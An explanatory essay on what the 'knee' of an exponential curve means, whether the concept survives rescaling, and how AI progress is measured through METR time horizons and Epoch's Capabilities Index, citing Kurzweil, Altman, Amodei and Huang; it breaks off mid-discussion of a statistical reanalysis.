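# The "knee" of exponential growth, and whether generative AI has passed it

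## Exponential growth and the claims made about its knee

The "knee" of an exponential curve is the point where growth that has looked slow seems to turn steep. Writers on technology have used the term for decades. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have applied it to generative AI, computer systems that produce text, images, code and other material on request. Some think generative AI is just reaching its knee, while others think it is well past it.

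### Five kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal period, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. Many things grow in other ways. The table shows five quantities over ten periods, each starting at 1. The last two columns are for the exponential quantity only and give the height of each point, in millimetres, on a chart 100 mm tall.

| Period | Linear | Quadratic (parabolic) | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic | Exponential, ordinary scale (mm) | Exponential, logarithmic scale (mm) |
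|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 16 | 1.6 | 13.9 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 5 | 6 | 36 | 32 | 1.8 | 24.4 | 3.1 | 50 |
| 6 | 7 | 49 | 64 | 2.2 | 39.3 | 6.3 | 60 |
| 7 | 8 | 64 | 128 | 2.8 | 56.4 | 12.5 | 70 |
| 8 | 9 | 81 | 256 | 3.7 | 72.1 | 25 | 80 |
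| 9 | 10 | 100 | 512 | 5.5 | 83.8 | 50 | 90 |
| 10 | 11 | 121 | 1,024 | 11.0 | 91.2 | 100 | 100 |

The linear column uses the formula 1 + t, the quadratic (1 + t)², the exponential 2^t, the hyperbolic 11/(11 − t) and the logistic 100/(1 + 99/2^t), where t is the number of periods elapsed.

The linear quantity gains 1 every period. The quadratic quantity gains 3, then 5, then 7, with each gain 2 larger than the last. The exponential quantity doubles every period. It trails the quadratic one for the first five periods (32 against 36 at period 5), but by period 10 it is more than eight times as large.

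The hyperbolic quantity is 11 divided by the time left until period 11, and it is the smallest number in most rows of the table. At period 10 it only equals the linear quantity. It reaches 22 half a period later and 44 a quarter of a period after that. Just before period 11 it overtakes the exponential quantity, and it goes on to exceed any finite number as period 11 approaches. An exponential quantity also gets very large, but it is finite on every date.

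The logistic quantity nearly matches the exponential one at first (7.5 against 8 at period 3), then slows and levels off. Its graph is shaped like a stretched letter S, so it is commonly called an S-curve. The quantity levels off at its ceiling, which is 100 here. The inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten, is at half the ceiling on a logistic curve. Here that is 50, which the quantity passes between periods 6 and 7, when it makes its largest gain in a single period.

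On an ordinary scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the exponential quantity has risen only about 3 mm by the halfway mark, and it covers the upper half of the chart in the final period alone. People have this picture in mind when they speak of a knee. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 512 to 1,024. Each doubling adds 10 mm, and the same numbers make a straight line.

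The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each period, its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) periods, so growth of 10% a year means a doubling about every 7.3 years. Doubling times tell the five forms apart better than the look of a chart does:

- In exponential growth the doubling time is constant.
- In linear and quadratic growth it keeps getting longer. The linear quantity doubles in one period at the start of the table and would need eleven to double again at the end.
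- In hyperbolic growth each doubling takes half as long as the one before.
- In logistic growth it lengthens as the ceiling comes nearer, and past half the ceiling there is no room left for another doubling.

Growth is faster than exponential if its doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is one example, and it would reach infinity on a finite date. A growth rate can also change once and then stay at its new level, and the date of that change is called a break.

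Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are two measures of AI progress. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The ECI is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from the model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests of the field.

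### A word with two opposite meanings

In its plainest sense, a knee is a visible bend in a curve, either upward or downward. Engineers mostly use the word for a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Electrical engineers were using it this way by the 1910s to describe how a coil magnetises iron. The magnetism builds quickly until the iron nears saturation, and past the knee a stronger current adds little. In optimization, the knee is the point where returns start to diminish and further effort stops being worthwhile.

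Someone who uses the word in the engineers' sense and reads that AI has reached the knee will therefore expect disappointing years ahead, while a futurist will expect the reverse. The logistic quantity in the table has a knee in both senses, since its graph bends upward in the early periods and levels off in the late ones. From here on, "knee" means the upward bend unless otherwise noted. Where that bend appears to be depends on how the axes are drawn.

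"Inflection" has a similar double life. In mathematics the inflection point of an S-curve is where the slowing begins. In business it usually means a take-off. Fortune (2026) reported Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, telling analysts in February that "we have now seen the inflection of agentic AI", by which he meant that demand was surging. (Agentic AI is AI that carries out tasks of many steps, using software tools as it goes.)

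### Kurzweil's knee

The futurist and inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularize the phrase. He had already set out his argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), where he defined exponential growth as multiplication by a constant factor in each unit of time and complained that forecasters extend the recent pace in a straight line. He illustrated it with the tale of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Halfway across the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, one large field's worth, and the emperor begins to take notice. The full board holds 18 million trillion. Kurzweil estimated that computers had by then doubled slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, which put them at the middle of the board.

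He also gave a real-world example, the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everybody noticed.

In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the knee as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable", and wrote that beyond it growth "turns explosive and profoundly transformative". He marked it on a chart with a linear scale and illustrated it with a parable about a man who leaves his lake for a few weeks when lily pads cover less than 1% of it. Seven more doublings multiply the pads 128-fold, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. In 2005, seventeen years before ChatGPT was released, Kurzweil wrote that both the capacity of information technology and the pace at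 which one basic technique replaces another were "beginning to reach" the knee.

Kurzweil's knee thus depends partly on how observers perceive the growth. A blogger who heard him speak at Microsoft interpreted it the same way, and *Kurzweil @ Microsoft* describes the "knee point" as the moment when everyone realizes that the growth was never linear.

Kurzweil also claimed that computing speed per dollar had grown faster than exponentially. When he plotted it on a logarithmic scale for 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century, he expected a straight line but got another upward curve. The doubling time had shrunk from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one. He called this "double" exponential growth, which still gives a finite value on every date.

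Kurzweil uses the "Singularity" of his title to mean the period when technological change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. The word comes from mathematics, where, he explains, it refers to what happens when a constant is divided by a number that approaches zero. The hyperbolic column of the table shows this kind of growth. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California site, also traces the name to a function that shoots off toward infinity. It reports Kurzweil's forecast that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human being can, and that the Singularity will arrive by 2045. Kurzweil grants, however, that growth rates will stay finite and says that they will only look vertical to people living through them.

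### Altman's smooth curve

On 10 June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a short essay on his blog titled *The Gentle Singularity*. It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which nothing can turn back, so the line implies that humanity has already crossed such a threshold.

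Further down, Altman instead describes the long arc of exponential progress as "one smooth curve" that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". On that description, every year looks like the start of the steep part to the people living in it. He still expects the rate of progress to keep rising, because researchers use today's AI to build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and because revenue from AI pays for more of the data centres it runs on.

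### Amodei's exponentials

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, often talks about "the exponential". His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) sets out the risks he expects from powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his forecast there that if the exponential continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He says a decade-long track record supports the exponential. In another passage, quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes, Amodei contrasts the swings of public opinion with "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities".

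His best-known remark came the next month, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. By "the end" Amodei meant the arrival of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though out of context the remark sounds like a forecast of a plateau. He described models progressing from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to doctoral and professional work. He gave the country of geniuses a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and thought AI would do software engineering from start to finish in one or two years. Patel asked why such capable AI would not spread through the economy at once. Amodei answered that the models' abilities are growing on one fast exponential and that adoption by firms follows on another, slowed by legal review, security checks and old software.

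Amodei cited his own company's revenue as evidence. Anthropic's revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Tenfold growth in a year means doubling about every 3.6 months. He added that this curve obviously cannot go on forever, since "the GDP is only so large", and guessed that it would bend somewhat within the year. So he is treating revenue, at least, as an S-curve whose ceiling is set by GDP.

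By June, Amodei was describing growth with computing power instead of growth over time. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the scaling laws of AI predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power", and that another year or two of them would probably be enough for the country of geniuses. The two kinds of growth differ because computing power grows at its own rate. In the interview with Patel, he had described test results as "log-linear" in the length of training, meaning that multiplying the training time by a given factor adds a fixed number of points. Whether that counts as exponential progress depends on how much capability each point represents.

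### Huang's parabola

On 20 May 2026 Huang closed Nvidia's quarterly call with investors by saying, "Demand has gone parabolic." He explained that agentic AI had arrived and now did work worth paying for, so AI model companies were racing to get more computing capacity (NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $82 billion, up 85% on a year earlier and 20% on the previous quarter.

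Traders say that a price has "gone parabolic" when its chart bends sharply upward, and Huang was plainly using their slang. Taken literally, the word is wrong for exponential growth. A parabola is the graph of a quadratic quantity, whose percentage growth shrinks as it gets larger. The one in the table grows by 300% in the first period and by 21% in the tenth. A short stretch of a parabola looks much like a short stretch of an exponential curve on an ordinary scale, which may be how the slang arose. The two look different on a logarithmic scale. Drawn on the same axis as the exponential quantity, the quadratic one climbs about 52 mm in its first five periods and only 17 mm in the next five.

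Nvidia's sales growth was speeding up that quarter. Sales had grown 85% over the year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 13.5 months, and 20% in the latest quarter, which corresponds to about 11.4 months. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors that year-on-year growth had risen for a third quarter running. The word Huang chose to describe these sales refers to growth that is slower than exponential in the long run, but nobody on the call misunderstood him.

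### The question

Kurzweil was writing about information technology as a whole, Altman about scientific and technical progress, Amodei about what models can do and what his company earns, and Huang about orders for computing hardware. Each has its own doubling time, and one can speed up while another holds steady or slows down. Anyone asking whether generative AI has passed the knee therefore has to specify a measure. They can then ask whether its doubling time has shortened, stayed the same or begun to lengthen, and whether the answer also holds for the work people get done with these systems.

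## Whether an exponential curve has a knee

Judging whether AI has passed the knee requires a definition of the knee, and a pure exponential curve has no point that could supply one. The bend people see depends on how the curve is plotted, and changing the range of the vertical axis moves it to a different date. A few lines of algebra prove this.

### Stretching the axis shifts the curve

Write an exponential quantity as y = A·e^(rt), where A is its value at time zero, t is time, r is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. Its doubling time is ln 2 / r. Now stretch the vertical axis by a factor c, so that every point stands c times as high:

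c·A·e^(rt) = A·e^(r(t + ln c / r))

The right-hand side is the original curve shifted left by ln c / r. Stretching the vertical axis by a factor of 2 shifts the curve by one doubling time, and stretching it by 1,024 shifts it by ten. Suppose the curve had a true knee. Stretching the axis changes heights but not dates, so the knee would have to stay at the same date. But the stretched curve is also the original shifted left, so the knee would have to move to an earlier date. This is a contradiction, so an exponential curve has no true knee.

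A logistic curve passes the same test. Stretching it vertically leaves its inflection point on the same date, because the ceiling and the halfway mark rise together. An exponential curve has a timescale, its doubling time, but no special date.

### Where the bend is sharpest

Someone might still want to calculate where the curve turns most sharply. Mathematicians measure this by the curvature, y″ / (1 + y′²)^(3/2), where y′ is the slope and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For an exponential curve with slope s, y″ equals r·s, so the curvature is

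r·s / (1 + s²)^(3/2)

The curve hardly turns far to the left, where it is almost flat, or far to the right, where it is almost vertical. Its curvature peaks in between, where the derivative of the curvature with respect to the slope s is zero. That condition reduces to 1 + s² = 3s², which gives s = 1/√2, or about 0.71, an angle of about 35 degrees.

So the curve bends most sharply at exactly one point, at the height y = 1/(r√2), where its slope is about 0.71. But that slope is measured in units of y per unit of time, so the point's location depends on the units chosen. If a time horizon doubles every 4 months and is plotted in minutes against months, the bend is sharpest when the horizon reaches 4.1 minutes. If the horizon is plotted in hours instead, the bend is sharpest at 4.1 hours. The horizon takes log2(60) = 5.9 doublings to grow from 4.1 minutes to 4.1 hours, so changing the units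 alone moves the knee by almost two years.

| Unit of the time horizon | Unit of calendar time | Horizon at the sharpest bend | Date of the bend, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Months | 4.1 minutes | |
| Hours | Months | 4.1 hours | 23.6 months later |
| Minutes | Years | 20 seconds | 14.3 months earlier |
| Hours | Years | 20 minutes | 9.3 months later |

Because a time horizon is a length of time, both axes could use the same unit. The curve would then bend most sharply at a horizon of 4.1 months, whichever unit was chosen. The date of that bend would still depend on whether a month of work means the 730 hours in a calendar month or the roughly 167 hours a person works in one. That choice shifts the date by eight and a half months. In either case, the growth rate is the same at the bend as at every other point on the curve.

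As early as 1943, two textbook writers complained about people who discussed the knee of a curve when its location depended on the chosen scales. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) marked the knee on a chart whose vertical axis is labelled "technology capability" and numbered up to 160, with no unit.

Most people never calculate a curvature. They look at a picture, and in a picture the shape of the frame does the work of the units. Consider a square chart that covers seven years of a quantity that doubles every 7 months, with the latest value at the top. The chart holds twelve doublings. The line reaches its sharpest bend at 8.5% of the chart's height, about 3.6 doublings before the right-hand edge, which is 25 months. That is true whatever year the chart ends:

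- A chart that ends in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, has its knee in September 2020.
- A chart that ends in October 2026 has its knee in September 2024.
- A chart that ends in October 2036 will have its knee in September 2034, if the growth lasts that long.

All three viewers would conclude that growth took off about two years ago. On a chart twice as wide as it is tall, the bend would move 7 months closer to the present. The smooth curve that Altman described looks flat behind and vertical ahead from every point.

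### Kurzweil and his critics

In September 2005, soon after Kurzweil's book went on sale, a reader who had reached page 10 complained on his blog that exponential curves have no knees. He wrote that the apparent knee is always near the right-hand edge of the graph, so people will always think it has only just happened. One commenter replied that there was a knee on Kurzweil's own graphs, because Kurzweil had scaled them to show the period he cared about. Another suggested that the knee was the moment when a trend starts to affect most people's daily lives.

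A few months later the technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, used the same argument against the Singularity itself. On an ordinary scale, an exponential curve seems to shoot up toward infinity at whatever date the chart stops, so Kelly calls the Singularity a "traveling mirage". He later added drawings by Philip Winston that illustrate this. The first shows a vertical wall 30 years ahead. Winston then extends the chart ten years at a time, and each time the old wall flattens and a new one appears at the edge.

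Kelly's other exhibit was a chart from Kurzweil's book called "Countdown to Singularity". It shows the milestones of cosmic and human history, and compares the gap between each milestone and the next with how long ago the milestone occurred, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall on a straight line. The journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and found that the Singularity was due immediately. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin, had he drawn the chart in 1800, would have found it due in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the point stands.)

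Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He was right that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is an ordinary calendar and the other axis is logarithmic, and even then only if something can sustain the growth. Kelly had also mistaken the line on this chart for exponential growth. The later milestones include the printing press at 539 years before 2000, the steam engine at 223, modern physics at 100 and the transistor at 50, each roughly half as long ago as the one before. If that pattern continued, milestones would pile up without limit as the year 2000 approached, so the growth would be hyperbolic. But the pile-up falls in 2000 only because the years are counted backward from 2000. Counting from another year, with a list of milestones that thins out toward the past in the same way, would move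 the pile-up to that year.

The list would probably thin out. The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected the data behind the chart, later wondered whether the crowding appeared only because people remember recent events as more important than distant ones. An acquaintance had just told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet.

Kurzweil conceded that exponential growth is smooth and that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". But he argued that it is still explosive once it reaches transformative levels, again using the internet as his example.

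Levels do matter, and the internet's growth to tens of millions of nodes had consequences that its growth to tens of thousands did not. But on this reading, Kurzweil's knee is a claim about what happened in the world when the curve reached a certain height, which the curve alone can't show. A quantity that grew in a straight line would also reach that height eventually. So the argument needs outside evidence that this particular level matters, and people will disagree about the level.

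A vague threshold does little harm if exponential growth is fast enough. This helps Kurzweil here, though he didn't make the argument himself. If two observers disagree a hundredfold about which level is transformative, they will date the knee 6.6 doublings apart. For a quantity that doubles every 4 months, that is a little over two years, and they may reasonably agree that the knee was "around then". For one that grows by 10% a year, it is 48 years.

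When Kelly reposted his essay in early 2026, a reader named Michael raised a better objection than Kurzweil's. In a phase transition, such as water coming to the boil, the temperature rises smoothly but the water's behaviour changes abruptly, and redrawing the temperature chart doesn't remove the boiling point. A reply, apparently from Kelly, conceded that he had confused the two ideas and that such a transition could come "any day now". This is consistent with the mathematics. No point on an exponential curve is mathematically special, but whatever the curve measures can still change abruptly at a particular value, as water does at its boiling point.

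Altman later told a podcast, on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026), who quote him in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, think he is wrong. If he still believes in one smooth curve, he must mean that it has reached a height that matters, not that it has changed shape. Checking this requires examining what AI does in the world.

### Modis's substitute

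Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, drew the same exponential curve on four vertical scales, and its apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. He concluded that Kurzweil's knee was at best a threshold that most observers would call high, and "clearly a source of bias". But he thought one could still ask how far the ceiling lies above the knee, because in his view nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially and every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve.

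Modis looked at three examples of growth. World population reached its knee at 28% of its ceiling if the population explosion began around 1950, or at 8% if it began in the seventeenth century. Cumulative oil production in the United States reached its knee at 10% of its ceiling, and the number of transistors on an Intel microprocessor, which had doubled every two years since the early 1970s, reached its knee at about 3%. Rounding generously, he allowed for growth of less than a hundredfold beyond any knee.

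Six years later Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, formally defined the knee as the point where an S-curve begins to depart noticeably from the exponential it started on. When a logistic quantity has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by p/(1 − p). The gap is 11% when the quantity is at a tenth of its ceiling and 100% when it is halfway. Modis took 15% as the point where nobody could still confuse the two curves. The gap reaches 15% when the quantity is at 13% of its ceiling, so it can still grow to about 7.7 times that size, or by roughly one order of magnitude. In the table of five kinds of growth, this happens at about period 4, when the logistic quantity is 13.9 and the exponential one is 16.

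This knee has an advantage over Kurzweil's. It is a percentage of the ceiling, which stays the same whether one counts in minutes or in hours, so redrawing the chart doesn't move it. It also has the opposite meaning, because it marks the start of a slowdown, as the engineers' knee does. On a logistic curve, the inflection point follows only 2.7 of the original doubling times later, or 11 months for a quantity that had been doubling every 4. If an AI time horizon stood at 10 hours at Modis's knee, it would never exceed 77 hours.

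The "order of magnitude" follows from the choice of a 15% gap. With a 5% gap the remaining growth would be 21-fold, and with a 30% gap only about fourfold. A 15% gap is also harder to see than Modis suggests. He describes it as a fraction of the final ceiling, but his numbers are fractions of the curve's current level. On a chart 100 mm tall with the ceiling at the top, the two curves would be 2 mm apart.

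Modis supports his definition by arguing that a process below 10% of its final size can't have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling at that stage can still be eaten by rabbits. His own figures are evidence against this. By his updated estimate, American oil production was at 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, yet cars had by then replaced almost all horses in personal transport.

The bigger difficulty is that one has to know the ceiling first. For transistors, Modis took the current level as the knee and calculated the ceiling from the number of doublings that Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, still expected. In 2006 that number was five, which put the knee at 3% of the ceiling, and in 2012 it was three, which put the knee at 12.5%. The knee moved later as time passed, as it does on Kurzweil's charts.

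Kurzweil had answered the S-curve objection before the book came out. He argued that each technological paradigm follows its own S-curve and that when one flattens, the next takes over, so the whole series can keep rising exponentially. Modis replied that the series as a whole also follows an S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves, and both series ended. Both men can be right, because a series of S-curves may look exponential for a very long time and still reach a limit. Neither argument establishes when that would happen.

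### Four claims that can be tested

"AI has passed the knee" can mean any of four things that don't depend on the bend in the chart, and each needs different evidence.

1. The level has crossed a threshold that matters. This is what remains of Kurzweil's knee. Whoever makes the claim should name the threshold before looking at the data, and should give a reason for it that doesn't depend on the curve. The point at which an AI system can do a day's work unaided for less than a person's wage would be a reasonable candidate. Then they need a measurement that clears the threshold by more than its margin of error, and signs that the expected consequences have followed. The growth rate is irrelevant, so a threshold can be crossed in a year when progress is slowing.

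2. The growth rate has risen at a break. Here the curve has a genuine bend, which shows on a logarithmic scale. Changing the units moves the whole line up or down on that scale and leaves its slope alone, so the bend stays put. Breaks can arise in quite ordinary ways. If a company sells 100 units of an old product, growing by 10% a year, and 1 unit of a new product that doubles every year, its total sales grow by 11% in the first year and by 82% in the eleventh. The evidence has to be a series, measured the same way throughout, in which two straight lines fit clearly better than one. It also has to run for long enough. A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold. A twofold error in either reading would go a long way toward hiding the difference. After two years the figures are 11-fold and 64-fold, which are much harder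 to confuse.

3. Growth has become faster than exponential. The line then keeps bending upward on a logarithmic scale, with ordinary calendar time along the bottom. At least three doublings in a row are necessary, each shorter than the last, because a single shortening would fit a break just as well. It matters which faster-than-exponential form the data follow. "Double" exponential growth, which Kurzweil claimed for computing, is itself an exponential curve when drawn on a logarithmic scale, so its apparent knee is just as movable. Hyperbolic growth does have a special date, the one on which it would reach infinity, and no change of units can shift it. Either way, the evidence has to be about the growth rate itself, since a high level of capability would fit ordinary exponential growth too.

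4. Growth has begun to slow toward a ceiling. This is the engineers' knee, and Modis's. Doubling times have to lengthen, but that alone isn't enough, because they lengthen in quadratic growth too, and quadratic growth has no ceiling. The early signs are also faint. At Modis's 13% mark, a doubling time of 4 months would have stretched only to about 4.6. Three perfect readings would pin down a logistic curve completely, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains, but a little noise in them leaves the turning point and the ceiling very uncertain. And if Kurzweil's cascade is at work, a slowdown in one technique may only mean that the next has yet to take over. Anyone who forecasts a plateau from the early data therefore also has to explain what will run short, and why nothing will replace it.

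## Choosing a measure of AI progress and a scale to plot it on

Testing any of the four claims requires a measure of AI progress, and a badly chosen measure can predetermine the answer. Most published AI results give the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a system answers correctly. Such a percentage cannot grow exponentially for long, because a score above 50% cannot double.

### Why percentage scores flatten

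FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, puts the best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 at about 5%. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, while Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, scored 88%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and soon afterwards it solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The test had lasted 14 months. (The first and last scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43.)

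On a chart, these scores look like a knee followed by a plateau, but the test alone could produce both bends. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a system's odds double every month. Its score then runs 5, 10, 17, 30, 46, 63, 77, 87, 93, 96 and 98%. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though the odds grow at a constant rate. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so this pattern is common.

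People fit exponential curves to percentages anyway. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes four such fits by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. One of them was for GDPval, a test that compares AI with human experts. Mollick's curve doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around 21 April 2026 and have AI beating the experts 110% of the time by the summer, which is impossible. The blogger is right about the curves, but then argues that the scores, taken at face value, are evidence that AI improvement is slowing. In the example above, the scores flatten in the same way even though progress has not slowed, because the test registers less of it.

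### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, avoids the 100% ceiling by rating tasks according to how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method.

They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours.

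METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of tasks without usable times.

Next, each AI system attempted each task about eight times, with software tools, and METR marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Longer tasks generally had lower pass rates. METR fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

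chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so if β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which the system reaches at a length of h/4^(1/β). With h at 2 hours and β at 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. For the systems that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The two horizons aren't independent, since both depend on h and β. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even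 though the altered results were strictly better. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve could drop more steeply, which lowered the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

Finally, METR plots each horizon on a logarithmic scale against the system's release date. The points lie close to a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said she and her colleagues had not expected "such a straight line".

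### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark by combining many of them, 41 as of mid-2026. Before one benchmark saturates, many systems have usually been tested on a harder one too, and Epoch AI uses their scores on both to estimate how much harder it is. The statistical method comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) adapted it to AI.

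Epoch AI gives each system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A system needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best systems gain 14 points a year, this takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. The same progress would therefore look steady on WeirdML and sudden on ARC-AGI.

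Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. A system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Because the raw scale is arbitrary, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. The index has no maximum. A value of 150 means nothing by itself, but Epoch intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

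The formula determines what "equally impressive" means. Rearranged, it sets the log odds of success equal to α(C − D), so each point multiplies a system's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. A gain of 14 points multiplies them by about 3 on WeirdML and by about 19 on ARC-AGI. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that such intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. He is right, and any straight line on the ECI therefore shows steady progress only if equal multiples of the odds are assumed to be equal steps.

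### One record of progress, two shapes

The highest ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch. The table lists three of Epoch's ECI values beside the time horizons that Lee (2026) gives for the same systems in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| System | Release | ECI | ECI gain | 50% time horizon | Horizon gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
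| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 points | 3 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 5.6 points | 12 hours | 9 hours |

On the ECI, the second gain is a little smaller than the first, but it took six months rather than eight, so the pace barely changed. On METR's horizon, measured in hours, the second gain for the same three systems is almost four times as large as the first. The two columns are consistent because equal gains on the ECI correspond to roughly equal multiples of the horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, adding 14 points a year means multiplying the horizon by about seven every year.

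The claim that AI is improving exponentially is therefore incomplete without a measure and its unit. The time horizon, measured in hours, grows exponentially. The ECI, measured in points, grows linearly, but 2 raised to the power of the ECI would grow exponentially, even though the AI systems would be the same.

If a fixed number of ECI points always matched one doubling of the time horizon, a break in one trend line would also appear in the other, but the match is loose. The table implies about 3 points per doubling and Epoch found 5, although the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that the table could also fit a figure above 4. Hours also have a practical meaning that points lack, because employers pay for work by the hour. The time horizon is therefore better for a claim about crossing a threshold, provided the hours mean what they seem to mean.

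### Equal multiples need not be equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. To check this assumption, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They started from a version of METR's curve in which all the systems share one value of β. METR had already found that this version predicted unseen results better than its standard one.

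They fitted two alternatives. The first keeps the shared slope but replaces the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data as long as difficulty never falls as human time increases. All 26 systems share one spline. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one for each system, and these did no better than the simple curve.

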